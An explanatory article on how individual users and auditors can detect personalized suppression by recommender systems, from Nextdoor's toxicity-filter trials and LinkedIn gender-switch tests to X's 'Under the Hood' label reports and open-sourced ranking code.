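# How individuals and auditors can detect personalized suppression by recommender systems

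## What personalized suppression is and why its target cannot see it

Social media platforms use recommender systems, which are software that selects and orders the posts each user sees. A post is suppressed when fewer people see it than would have without a particular rule, label or ranking choice in that software. The suppression is personalized when it applies only to certain viewers, certain authors or certain viewer-author pairs. Authors often get no notice, and the post looks normal on their own screens. Many users call this shadowbanning, and believing in it has effects whether or not it is happening. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, note that allegations of shadowbanning affect what people post, what advertisers fund and how regulators act.

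*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) analyses a trial of this kind that Nextdoor, a local network whose members join under their real names and home addresses, ran in late 2023. Software gave each new English-language post a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1 almost immediately. Nextdoor hid posts that scored 0.70 or higher from the newsfeeds of a random half of the members in the trial, and held back the notifications and emails that would have pointed them to those posts. The other half had no filter. In a sample of 100,000 members, those without the filter viewed an average of 0.085 offensive posts each, and those with it viewed 0.004, or 95% fewer.

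If a post scored 0.75, for example, neighbours in the unfiltered half could read it and reply, but it never appeared in the feeds of those in the filtered half. Nextdoor did not tell the author, who would have had some views, perhaps some replies, and no particular reason to suspect that the post was missing from some feeds.

### Where a feed can lose a post

A platform builds a feed in a series of steps each time a user opens the app. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its main feed, For You, and Wallaroo Media's *The X Algorithm Explained* (2026) and ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* both describe the steps. Platforms differ in the details, but most kinds of suppression happen in one of four stages: fetching, filtering, ranking or display.

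Fetching produces the candidate posts for a viewer's feed, and a post that isn't fetched cannot appear there. X (2026) describes two sources in the notes to its code: accounts the viewer follows, and a machine-learning search through everybody else's posts. A platform can suppress a post at this stage by withholding it from recommendations to people who don't follow its author. Followers still get the post, but it loses its main route to new readers.

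Filters then discard some candidates. On X they remove duplicates, old posts, the viewer's own posts and posts by accounts the viewer has blocked, and another check after ranking can remove more. X's *Our range of enforcement options* lists penalties for posts that break the rules, including removal from the For You and Following feeds and exclusion from search results and trends. Some of X's limits depend on the viewer. For example, X may withhold a post in a single country, or restrict sensitive media for viewers who are under 18 or have given no birth date.

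Ranking gives each remaining post a score for one particular viewer. Amnesty International's technical explainer *UK* (2025) examined the code that Twitter published in 2023, in which the score was a weighted sum of predicted reactions:

$$\text{score}(v,p)=\sum_k w_k \cdot \Pr(\text{viewer } v \text{ has reaction } k \text{ to post } p)$$

A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report −369. One extra percentage point in the predicted chance of a report therefore lowered a post's score by 3.69, about as much as 27 extra percentage points in the predicted chance of a reply would raise it. The predictions differ from viewer to viewer, so the same post could rank first in one person's feed and far down in another's without any rule targeting it. (X's current feed uses a model derived from its AI model Grok instead.) Down-ranking, or demotion, lowers a post's position on purpose. A lower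 position can amount to removal, because the system shows only the top-scoring candidates.

The display stage determines how much work a viewer must do to see what is left. For example, Twitter's "reply deboosts" moved a user's replies to the bottom of a conversation and hid them behind a "show more replies" prompt (Leerssen, 2023, *An end to shadow banning?*). Search selects content separately from the feed. Twitter could drop an account from search results, or only from the suggestions that appear as someone types a name.

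Authors do not see any of this happen to their own posts. The post stays on their profile page, so an author who checks there will see nothing wrong. One of the limits on X's list confines a post to that page.

### Viewers against posts

The table illustrates the author's position on a hypothetical platform with six users, where Ana has written three posts and Ben has written one. A 1 means the platform showed the post to that viewer, and a 0 means it did not. The totals exclude the author's own view.

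| Viewer | Ana's post 1 | Ana's post 2 | Ana's post 3 | Ben's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben, follows Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe, follows Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev, follows Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Elif, does not follow Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Farid, does not follow Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Ana can see her own row and the totals the platform gives her for her own posts (4, 0 and 2), but the platform holds the rest of the data.

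If suppression caused every 0 here, it occurred at three scopes. Ana's post 2 reached nobody but Ana, so the suppression applied to everyone. Her post 3 reached two of her followers but no strangers, so the suppression applied to a class of viewers, in this case strangers. A class can also be a country, an age group or, as at Nextdoor, a randomly chosen half of the members. Dev follows Ana and received Ben's post, which shows that Dev uses the platform. None of Ana's posts reached Dev, so the suppression applied to a single author-viewer pair.

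Suppression for everyone is the easiest to notice. Leerssen points out that all engagement stops, so any author with an audience soon suspects something and can check by logging out or asking a friend to look. Under the other two scopes, the total looks ordinary. Post 3's total of 2 could have come from any of ten pairs of viewers, and Ana cannot tell which. If an author has 1,000 followers and a post normally reaches 400 of them, suppressing it for one of those 400 lowers the count to 399.

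Most platforms show authors little beyond total views and engagement, according to Leerssen. These totals vary from post to post for many reasons, which hides even fairly large losses from suppression. A platform that wanted to avoid detection could also lower a post's rank gradually, so that no sudden drop appeared.

### Exposure with the rule, minus exposure without it

Even the complete table would leave something out, because a 0 does not come with a cause. Exposure is the event that a particular viewer is shown a particular post. To say that a rule suppressed a post, one has to compare the exposure that happened under the rule with the exposure that would have happened without it:

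$$S_{vp}=Y_{vp}(\text{with the rule})-Y_{vp}(\text{without the rule})$$

Here $Y_{vp}$ is 1 if viewer $v$ gets post $p$ and 0 otherwise. A result of −1 means that the rule kept the post from that viewer. A result of 0 means that the rule made no difference, perhaps because the viewer would not have seen the post anyway. A result of +1 can occur because removing one post lets another move up into the free slot. The sum over all viewers is the post's total gain or loss of reach. Even a rule that applies to everyone will have uneven effects on this measure, so whether suppression is personalized depends on whom the rule applies to.

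Nobody can observe what the same viewer sees both with and without a filter at the same moment. The Nextdoor trial instead assigned members at random to a filtered or an unfiltered half, and used the unfiltered half to estimate what the filtered half would have seen without the filter. Filtered members saw an average of 0.004 offensive posts and unfiltered members saw 0.085, so the estimated effect was −0.081 offensive posts per member. This average does not identify which members missed which posts.

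A rule can also have little effect. In an earlier Nextdoor trial, from 2022, the filter acted on a comment only after another member had reported it, and views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. Grüning and Katsaros think the most likely reason is that much of the viewing happened before the filter acted.

The weak point of the definition is the phrase "without the rule", because no feed is neutral. Some critics argue that demotion is therefore entirely relative, since every post ranks below some other post. Leerssen counts an adjustment as demotion only if the platform makes it after calculating a post's relevance from expected engagement. A penalty for "borderline" content is then a demotion, but a low score because the viewer would probably be bored is not. The formula above is broader. An auditor can use it to measure the effect of either the penalty or the boredom prediction, but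 must specify which one to remove. Without a specified rule, the question of whether "the algorithm" suppressed a post has no definite answer.

### Why low reach alone is not suppression

Ordinary causes can explain many zeros. An audience may lose interest, stronger posts may compete for the same slots, or the author may post while most followers are asleep, so something Dev did could explain the three zeros. The platform may also have changed its ranking for everyone. X's *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited* adds blocks, mutes, spam detection, technical faults and the experiments that X constantly runs on its users. Mutes are especially hard for an author to rule out because X does not reveal them.

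Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, measured how often Reddit users who suspect a shadowban are wrong. The forum r/ShadowBan has a bot that tells people who post there whether Reddit has shadowbanned their account. In the decade after the forum opened in 2011, 52,539 users posted 94,173 times. Reddit had shadowbanned the poster's account in 3,247 of those posts, or 3.4%. The researchers also surveyed 500 users who suspected a ban in 2021. The most common reason, given by 16%, was less engagement than they had expected.

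The 96.6% false-alarm figure may include people who posted on r/ShadowBan for other reasons, such as curiosity. It also includes any users whose posts merely ranked lower, because the study counted only Reddit's account-wide ban, which hides everything a user writes. So the study is good evidence that disappointing engagement is a poor sign of a total ban, but it doesn't measure how often posts are demoted.

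Even so, a drop in engagement was the most common way that users diagnosed their own shadowban, at 44%, in a representative US survey that Ibrahim and Girmay cite. Their objection to view counts on TikTok applies to many other platforms too. A view count depends on both how the platform distributed a post and how the audience behaved, and only the platform's internal logs could separate the two.

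### The speaker's question and the reader's question

An author who wants to know whether a post arrives is asking about a column of the table. The author knows the post exists but has no list of the people who received it. A reader who wants to know what the platform is holding back is asking about a row, and can see only the posts that arrived, not the others that might have.

The reader's question is easier to overlook because a missing post leaves no gap on the screen. Unfiltered members in Nextdoor's later trial viewed about 148 posts each on average, and about one view in 1,700 was of an offensive post. A filtered member would hardly notice so small a loss. The filter did not measurably change how often members visited, how much they read or how much they posted. Members also showed little curiosity when the filter was disclosed. In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor gave them a switch from "Filter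 Comments" to "All Comments", and they used it less than 1% of the times it appeared.

Some readers do mind that posts may be hidden from them. In *Twitter and Shadow Banning* (2018), a blogger wrote "I guess I have no way of knowing" about whether Twitter's ranking had hidden posts by accounts the blogger followed. In fact, a reader can compare an author's profile with the feed, but has to think of that author first. If Dev did this and told Ana, they would both know that her posts were not reaching him, but not why.

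### What people mean by "shadowban"

The word "shadowban" comes from web forums, probably from the moderators of Something Awful in 2001. A shadowbanned user could keep posting and saw the posts appear as usual, but nobody else could see them. Forum operators hoped that spammers and troublemakers who got no replies would lose interest and leave. Facebook, now Meta, filed a patent in 2011 that describes doing the same with comments, showing a blocked comment to its author so that the author does not find out it was blocked. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* reports that a Meta spokesperson said the company's patents do not necessarily cover technology it uses.

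The meaning of "shadowban" has widened since then. Platforms now leave up a good deal of content but keep it out of recommendations, search results and feeds, a practice that Gillespie, in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, calls "reduction". Users and researchers came to call this shadowbanning too. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020) uses the term for any technique that artificially limits the visibility of particular users or posts. Leerssen finds that the old and new uses both involve secrecy, in that the platform imposes a restriction the affected person cannot detect. A shadowban in this sense is any limit on the visibility of an account or post that the platform does not disclose to its author.

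Because "shadowbanning" has both a broad and a narrow meaning, a platform can deny it by using the narrow one. In July 2018 Vice News reported that some prominent Republicans were missing from Twitter's automatic search suggestions, and President Trump accused the company of shadowbanning them. Greenberg (2018), in *Shadow banning*, defined the term broadly to include any practice that limits someone's reach. According to ITPro, Twitter wrote "We do not shadow ban" after defining the practice narrowly, as making content undiscoverable "to everyone except the person who posted it" without that person's knowledge.

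In the same statement, Twitter acknowledged that it ranked tweets and search results, and that users might have to visit an account's profile to find its tweets even if they followed it. By Twitter's definition, only Ana's post 2 could be a shadowban. Her posts 1 and 3 don't qualify, even though neither reached Dev, because someone else saw them. Nothing in the Nextdoor trial qualifies, for the same reason.

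The Blog of the APA's *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (2025) calls this kind of denial a "semantical sleight-of-hand" and says some researchers would rather drop the word. By 2023 Twitter, under new ownership, was more open about the practice itself. Its *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach* described "visibility filtering" as one of the company's existing enforcement actions and conceded that Twitter, like other platforms, had not been transparent about using it.

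The vocabulary remained muddled. That September, an article in Fortune explained that limiting a post's visibility "isn't actually shadowbanning", then suggested that suppressing accounts without a paid subscription would qualify. In August 2026, X began testing a tool that gives users a monthly report on the labels that can limit their visibility. Roboin Blog's *I tried X’s official shadowban checker, “Under the hood”* (2026) observed that X avoided the word "shadowban" in its announcement.

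## How one person can test whether posts reach other people

Ana, the hypothetical author in the table above, can see only her own screen and her totals. To find out whether a post reaches other people, she also needs to know what appears on their screens. Several checks take only minutes and can give a conclusive answer, so they should come first. Comparing view counts takes the longest and provides the weakest evidence, although many people start there.

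### The checks in order

Ana should run each check on both the post she suspects is restricted and a comparison post, which is a recent public post by someone else on a similar subject. If both are missing, the cause is probably a problem with the platform or with how she is checking, rather than a restriction on her.

| What Ana finds | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A logged-out browser opens the comparison post but not hers | Her post is not fully public | Her own privacy settings, or a country or age limit |
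| A logged-out browser opens her post | The platform has not taken it down | Whether it appears in any feed or search |
| An unconnected account's search finds only the comparison post | Her post is missing from that search, for that viewer, at that moment | Slow indexing, or the viewer's own filters |
| Her name does not come up as someone types it | The suggestions omit her for that viewer | Better-known accounts with similar names |
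| Her reply is behind a "show more replies" prompt | The platform ranks the reply low for that viewer | Whether a penalty or ordinary ranking put it there |
| Followers get the post in their feeds and strangers do not | It is not spreading beyond followers, at least in this group | Whether strangers would have got it without a restriction |
| Her views have fallen | The platform counted fewer views | Almost every cause, including a broken counter |

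Before starting, Ana should rule out faults and announced changes by checking the platform's status page and recent announcements, and by seeing whether authors who write about unrelated subjects have the same trouble. She should also read any notices about her own account. According to *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?* (Rekdal, 2022), Instagram's Account Status shows professional accounts whether the platform may recommend their content to people who don't follow them. X's monthly label report is a newer example.

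Platforms sometimes notify users that they are limiting an account's reach. Nadja Glatt runs an Instagram account for the German protest group Omas gegen Rechts ("Grannies Against the Right"), with more than 116,000 followers. She told ver.di publik (*Im Schatten der Algorithmen*, 2026) that she had learned her account was not being shown to strangers because of a breach of community standards. Instagram never told her which posts were at fault. The lack of a notice is much weaker evidence that posts are reaching people, since a platform need not disclose every limit.

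Next, Ana can paste the post's link into a private browser window, then use an account with no connection to hers to look for the post. Checking with only one other account can mislead her. The Nextdoor trial hid offensive posts from a random half of members, so a second account would have had an even chance of being in the unfiltered half and seeing nothing wrong. With five separate accounts, the chance that all five would be in that half falls to about 3%.

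From the same account, Ana can search for an exact phrase from the post, type the first letters of her name, and open a conversation she has replied to. Some websites automate these checks, and researchers have used them on large numbers of accounts.

Ana can then ask both followers and strangers to look for her posts, and record the two groups separately. Risius and Blasiak warn in *What is shadowbanning?* that friends and followers may still see a post that the platform hides from others. It is better not to tell people which post she suspects. She can ask them to scroll through their feeds as usual and list which of her last five posts appeared before they search for the missing ones, because searching or visiting her profile may change what the feed shows next. Each record should include the date and time, the country, whether the person follows her and whether the post appeared in the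 feed or in search, preferably with a screenshot. People who didn't open the app should say so, so that Ana doesn't count them as people the post failed to reach.

A few reports can be informative. Suppose an ordinary post reaches 40% of the followers who open the app. The chance that five such followers would all miss it is $0.6^5$, or about 8%. For ten followers, it is about 0.6%.

If Dev, the follower who received none of Ana's posts, also had a 40% chance of receiving each one, he would miss three in a row 22% of the time and ten in a row 0.6% of the time. But his chance may be lower than 40%, because ordinary ranking will show him fewer of Ana's posts if he rarely reacts to them. A long run of misses is therefore poor evidence of a rule against her, though it is good evidence that her posts do not reach him.

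### Comments that only their author can see

A test on Reddit also has to cover individual comments, because volunteer moderators and automatic filters can remove a comment while its author still sees it. Reveddit is a website for finding such comments, and Risius and Blasiak also list a Reddit forum, r/CommentRemovalChecker, for this.

It is unclear how well Reveddit still works. In mid-2023, Reddit cut off Pushshift, a service that archived public posts and comments as they appeared, which let other sites show what had later disappeared. *Best Unddit Alternatives That Still Work in 2026* lists Reveddit among the tools that are "dead or severely limited" as a result. However, that page promotes a competing product and does not make clear whether Reveddit is dead or only limited.

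Reddit has since ended logged-out access to the machine-readable version of its pages, and Tech for Dev reports that many tools that relied on it now return nothing without showing an error. An author could mistake this empty result for a sign that no comments were removed. Anyone using a removal checker should therefore try it first on a comment they know a moderator removed. An author can also check a comment by opening its link from a second account, which is slower but needs no outside tool.

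Notices from Reddit may eventually make some of this testing unnecessary. According to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes*, Reddit has tested automatic messages to authors whose posts a moderator removes by hand. The test did not cover comments or automatic removals.

### How people diagnose themselves

Nicholas surveyed 1,205 US social media users about shadowbanning for a 2022 report by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit. Of these users, 274 (23%) believed a platform had shadowbanned them. CDT put the national share at nearly one in ten, so the sample must have overrepresented them. The 274 most often blamed their political views (39%) or their positions on social issues (29%).

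In this survey, 44% relied on a drop in engagement as a sign of suppression. Ibrahim and Girmay report that checking from a second account came next, at 42%, followed by hearing from other users who could no longer see the content. The second and third signs are versions of the checks above, and both are better evidence than the first.

Delmonaco and colleagues (2024) surveyed and interviewed users of different races, genders and sexual orientations about how they try to prove a shadowban. Many tested one another's suspicions and reported back, which the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation", according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Shadowbanning* (2024). Members of a group can check whether a post appears on one another's screens, which a single author can't do alone. But if they all follow one another, they will miss any restriction that affects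 only non-followers. Ibrahim and Girmay cite the same study for a weaker test, in which users treat a gap in views between two similar posts as definitive proof.

A fall in engagement is weak evidence mainly because restrictions are rare and falls are common. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a platform restricts 2% of accounts, and that a drop in engagement flags 80% of those and 15% of the rest. Out of 10,000 accounts, 200 are restricted and 160 of them notice a drop. Among the other 9,800, 1,470 notice one too. The probability that an account with a drop is restricted is then

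$$\Pr(\text{restricted}\mid\text{drop})=\frac{160}{160+1{,}470}\approx 10\%$$

The drop raises the probability of suppression from 2% to 10%. That is a reason to look further, but nine out of ten people who conclude from the drop alone that they are suppressed will be wrong. The 10% depends heavily on the 2% starting figure. Studies of Twitter that Risius and Blasiak cite found that 3% to 6.2% of accounts had at least one shadowban. Starting from 6.2%, the probability would rise to 26%.

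A second check helps much more. Suppose that searching from an unconnected account fails to find the post for 60% of restricted accounts and 2% of unrestricted ones. Of the 1,630 accounts with a drop, 96 restricted and about 29 unrestricted ones would also fail this check, so the probability of restriction rises to about 77%. This assumes that a drop in engagement and a failed search have separate causes among unrestricted accounts. An outage can cause both, so Ana should rule out faults first.

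### A randomized self-experiment

If the post is visible everywhere Ana looks, she may still suspect that the platform ranks some of her posts lower because of a particular feature, such as an outside link or a certain word. She can test this by choosing at random which posts include that feature.

She first writes a batch of posts that would make sense with or without the feature she is testing, such as a link. She decides the number of posts in advance so that she can't stop as soon as the results look interesting. She then uses a random number generator to pick half of them to carry the link. She publishes all of them on a preset schedule and records each post's views once, at the same age, such as seven days. Checking every hour would add almost no information because successive readings of the same post are nearly identical, as Ibrahim and Girmay found on TikTok.

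Views are very uneven, and one viral post can swamp an average. Ana therefore takes the natural logarithm of each count (adding 1 to every count first if any are zero) and compares the two averages:

$$D=\overline{\log(\text{views})}_{\text{link}}-\overline{\log(\text{views})}_{\text{no link}}$$

If $D$ is −0.69, the posts with links typically got half as many views, because $e^{-0.69}\approx 0.5$.

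A permutation test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. A computer shuffles the "link" and "no link" labels among the posts thousands of times and recalculates $D$ each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction. If the link makes no difference to any post, the real labels are equivalent to another random shuffle, so a p-value of 5% or less will occur no more than about one time in twenty. With three posts in each group, the labels can be assigned in only 20 ways, and even the most extreme result has a p-value of 10%. A p-value below 5% requires at least four posts in each group.

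Detecting a realistic effect takes far more posts. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the 5% level, each group needs approximately

$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of log views and $\delta$ is the true difference in log views. Ana can estimate $\sigma$ from her old posts. A value of 1 means that about two-thirds of posts get between 0.37 and 2.7 times her typical views. In that case, she needs about 33 posts per group to detect a halving and about 315 to detect a 20% fall. At one post a day, the first experiment takes a little over two months and the second about 21 months. Pairing posts on similar subjects and randomizing within each pair can reduce the number, because it removes some of the ordinary variation.

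A clear result would show that links reduce Ana's views, but not whether the platform penalizes links or her audience dislikes them. If the platform restricts her whole account, views fall equally for both groups of posts, and the experiment can't detect the restriction. A penalty triggered by a linked post may also reduce views of the next post without a link, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Because the experiment measures total views, it can't reveal that one follower sees none of her posts. If she tests twenty harmless features, she should expect about one to look harmful by chance.

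### The LinkedIn gender-switch trials

In late 2025, women on LinkedIn changed the gender on their profiles to see whether their posts would reach more people. *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* (Davis, 2025) traces the trend to the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, who asked two men to publish the same content as them. Gallop's post reached 801 people and one of the men's reached 10,408, although the women together had more than 150,000 followers and the men together had about 9,400.

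Others then changed their own profiles. Lucy Ferguson changed her name for 24 hours and reported 818% more impressions than in the previous seven days (Hinchliffe, 2025, *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*). Rosie Taylor changed only her gender setting and reported a 220% rise in people reached.

These effects are large, but none of the participants whose methods the press described assigned the change at random. Ferguson compared one day with the week before it. Had she picked that day at random from the eight, it would still have had a one-in-eight chance of being the best day even if the change had no effect, which gives a p-value of 12.5%.

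Several trials also changed more than one thing. Telford reports in *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* that Megan Cornish's impressions quadrupled within a week, but that she had also asked ChatGPT to make her content more "male coded". A woman whom Davis calls Michelle wrote more simply and directly during her week as "Michael". Davis adds that joining a viral trend can itself raise engagement, and that some participants were posting for the first time in a long while.

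Ordinary variation could produce some of these results. If the natural log of views roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, two posts by the same person will differ by a factor of four or more about a third of the time. In Carta's *Creating LinkedIn Content Right Now Is Weird*, one LinkedIn author reported 28,873 impressions for one post and 181,026 for the next, even though the first drew more reactions, comments and reposts. Rachel Maron's increase, from under 150 impressions to 30,717 for the same content, is too large for that variation to explain. The repost may have happened to go viral during the trend, or the switch may have had a real effect.

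Successes were also more likely to attract attention. Telford reviewed hundreds of posts and comments and found that some people of both sexes saw no meaningful change. Cass Cooper, who is Black, saw her reach fall when she presented herself as a white man and fall further when she presented herself as a Black man.

LinkedIn replied that its systems do not use gender to decide how visible a post is. Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?* quotes the company as having tested "a number of these posts" and found that gender and pronouns did not influence their distribution. That test addresses the claim about the gender setting more directly than the users' trials do, but outsiders cannot check it without the data. It also does not rule out indirect effects. LinkedIn had announced in August 2025 that it was using large language models to help choose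 content, and a model that favours a clipped, businesslike style could disadvantage many women without using the gender field. Michelle concluded that the system was not "explicitly sexist" but seemed to undervalue ways of writing commonly associated with women.

A user could test the gender setting properly by switching it to male in four randomly chosen weeks out of eight, while keeping her name, photo and writing style the same. Because LinkedIn posts can gain views days later, she would publish only on the first five days of each week and count each post's views two days after publishing it. If her posts vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, eight weeks would probably be enough to detect a fourfold effect like Cornish's. To test writing style instead, she would keep the setting fixed and randomize the wording of each post.

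The existing trials therefore do not show that LinkedIn suppresses women's posts, though the company's reply does not rule out that its feed treats men's and women's writing differently.

### The TikTok complaints of January 2026

In the last week of January 2026, days after TikTok's US business came under new ownership, users reported that their videos were getting no views. Many suspected censorship, particularly of videos that criticized President Trump or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or mentioned Jeffrey Epstein, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *TikTok faces app deletions, censorship claims and glitches*. California Governor Gavin Newsom announced an investigation.

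TikTok said a power outage at a partner's data center had caused bugs, including one that temporarily showed creators zero views even when people had watched their posts, according to the Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026). Oracle confirmed in Reuters' *Oracle Blames TikTok Content Issues on Data Center Outage* (2026) that a weather-related power outage at one of its data centers had affected TikTok.

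A user who had followed the checklist would have found the reports of an outage at the first step and postponed comparing views. A counter stuck at zero doesn't show whether a video reached anyone. Asking a few people whether the video had appeared in their feeds could have distinguished a counting fault from a distribution failure. But even a video that had reached nobody would have been weak evidence of censorship, because TikTok acknowledged problems with video distribution and the For You page as well as with its analytics, according to IBTimes UK's *What Caused TikTok Outage in the US?* (2026).

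A user would have needed neutral videos for comparison to tell an outage from suppression. An outage should affect cooking videos about as often as videos about ICE, and any gap between them should disappear once the outage is fixed. The user could have uploaded both kinds in random order from the same account and asked strangers to look for them. Complaints about political videos alone were not enough to tell which explanation was right, because people whose cooking videos failed had less reason to suspect censorship.

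IBTimes UK noted that TikTok had not said how long the outage lasted or provided independent verification. Oracle's statement supports the claim that an outage happened, but not that it caused every problem. Michigan Public (2026) reported that some users could not send the word "Epstein" in direct messages, and that a TikTok spokesman told NPR the exact cause was still under review. A power cut is a poor explanation for a block on one word. Users could have tested for such a block by repeatedly sending that word and several neutral ones, in random order, from the same account.

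## What the platform's own records and the law can tell you

Ana's tests can show that a post is missing from someone's screen, but only the platform's records can show whether a rule kept it off. Some platforms now show authors part of those records, and European law entitles authors there to more. X has gone furthest in one respect, by listing the labels on an author's posts and publishing much of the code that acts on them.

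### X's "Under the Hood" report

X began testing a monthly report called "Under the Hood" in August 2026. Elon Musk, X's owner, had announced work on such a feature in late 2022, according to *Twitter/X previews what ‘shadowbans’ will look like* (Morris, 2023). Social Media Today reported that X first offered it to a random group of accounts. By November, according to popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026), it was open to free and paid accounts that were at least a year old and had published at least ten posts in the previous month, which would exclude Ana, who has three posts.

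The report lists visibility labels, which are tags that X attaches to a post or an account and that can limit where it appears. Roboin Blog published a complete example from its author's own account:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period | 1 to 31 July 2026 |
| Date X generated the report | 8 August 2026 |
| Posts in the period | 383 |
| Post label | SPAM_HIGH_RECALL |
| Description | Automated systems detected possible spam |
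| Effect | Hidden from recommendations to non-followers |
| Posts with this label | 2 (0.52%) |
| Account labels | None |

A classifier with high recall catches most of the cases it is meant to find, but it usually also produces more false alarms. The label's name therefore suggests that X expects to tag some posts that are not spam.

A report like this can rule out an explanation for a drop in reach. If all 383 posts normally got the same number of views, losing every view of two of them would lower the month's total by about half a percent. That loss wouldn't explain why an author's reach had halved, unless those two posts would have been unusually popular.

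At first the report gave only totals, so the blogger could not tell which two posts X had labelled. Since 30 October, X has listed the individual posts, but only when fewer than 5% of the account's posts in the period received the same label. Both posts in the July example would now be listed, but if X had given twenty of the account's 383 posts the same label, it would list none of them. X would also never identify a labelled post for someone who published 20 posts or fewer in a month, because one post is at least 5% of the total. X thus withholds the details from the authors it labels most often, and from many who post only occasionally.

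The report also comes late. A post from 1 July was more than five weeks old when X generated the file. An author who suspects a restriction should run the checks from other accounts straight away and keep the results to compare with the report.

*X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* (Hutchinson, 2026) says that X added legal restrictions to the report in September, so it now shows whether X withheld a post because of a local law, and in which country. This is useful because an author in one country cannot easily see what is missing in another. In *About country withheld content*, X also commits to notifying affected users promptly unless it is prohibited from doing so. Meta has a similar but looser practice of telling users "in a majority of cases" which authority made the request and where the restriction applies, according to its *Content restrictions*.

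The July file doesn't include ranking scores, an estimate of lost views, or a field showing which viewers a label affected. The author's report would still be empty if X's software ranked a post near the bottom of every stranger's feed.

### How a label limits a post

A label's name is not enough to establish what the label did to a post, because its effect depends on separate rules. The notes to Twitter's 2023 code describe a set of rules, in order of priority, based on the content, the viewer and the relationship between them. The rules can drop a post, put a warning over it or pass a hint to the ranking system. Each context in which a viewer can request a post has its own rules, so one label can keep a post out of recommendations but have no effect on how it appears on the author's profile.

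X released the code for its current labels alongside the first Under the Hood reports. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes TechCrunch as saying the codebase is now 10 to 15 times its previous size. Clayton Bax, who publishes as Onyx Digital Intelligence, read the parts that handle reply spam and label storage.

Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* reports that each label has fields for countries, users, an expiry date and an experiment. The user field would allow X to apply a label only when particular accounts are looking, so in principle X could hide Ana's posts from Dev alone.

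The existence of a field does not show that X uses it, and Bax did not find out what values X writes into these fields. Some readers of Twitter's 2023 code made a similar mistake when they took a label as evidence of down-ranking. The label was probably only for misinformation about crises, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Solomon Messing pointed out that the code appeared to apply to Spaces, Twitter's live audio product, and not to ordinary tweets in the main feed.

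Bax also found that X can demote replies without labelling them. On one path through the code, an AI model gives a reply a score from 0 to 3. If the score is 0, the software tries to attach a label called RiskyHighVizReply, but it skips this step if the author has a high internal reputation score or the grey badge that X gives to governments and multilateral organisations. It saves the score of 0 in either case, so an exempt author's reply can be demoted in the conversation without getting a label.

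The finding applies only to conversations in which the original author or the person receiving the reply has more than 15,000 followers, and the accounts that escape the label are prominent. If someone like Ana got a 0, the software would also attach the label. Only X knows how often the exemption applies. Bax had not seen an Under the Hood report but inferred from the code that it would omit reply scores, and the published July file confirms this.

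X's code shows that it can store a demotion separately from a label. Aras also found, in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, that the system uses reply scores and predictions about the viewer. An author who gets an empty report can conclude that X listed no labels for that month, but not that every post competed on equal terms.

### What X left out of the code

X withheld most of the prompts, the written instructions it gives to the AI models that classify posts. According to a comment in the code, it did this "to reduce gameability of the system". Spammers who knew the instructions could word their posts to avoid detection. But without the instructions, an honest author can't find out what criteria the model was given when it classified a reply as spam.

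X also published only a small demonstration version of its ranking model, about three gigabytes in size, and the one that runs the feed is larger, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, adds that X had replaced several severity cutoffs with the placeholder 9.99. An outsider can follow the steps a post goes through but cannot calculate what happened to a particular post.

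Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, suggested that users give the code and their account data to a large language model and ask what affects their visibility. A model could help someone who doesn't read code find the rule behind a label, but its figures for the missing cutoffs would be guesses, as a human reader's would be.

Researchers had criticized an earlier release, in January 2026, on similar grounds. John Thickstun of Cornell University called it "redacted" and told Engadget that it gave a false impression that outsiders could audit the system (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz objected that X had published the code but not the model needed to run it. X addressed one complaint in the August release by restoring the weights it gives to different predicted reactions, which the January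 release had left out. Outsiders can now also run parts of the ranking system, according to Coleman, but with the demonstration model they cannot reproduce the feed that users see.

It is also unclear whether X runs the code it publishes. Musk promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Bax wrote in August that nobody outside X could verify that the published code matches what X runs without the production model. The code is good evidence of what X's software can do, but much weaker evidence of what it did to a particular author in July.

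### Account-status pages on Instagram and TikTok

Instagram and TikTok do not publish comparable code, but both have pages that authors can check in a minute or two. Instagram's Account Status page shows whether Instagram may recommend a professional account's posts to strangers. It also lists posts that Instagram has removed and features that the account cannot use. If something on the account prevents recommendations, the author can edit or delete it, or ask Instagram for a review.

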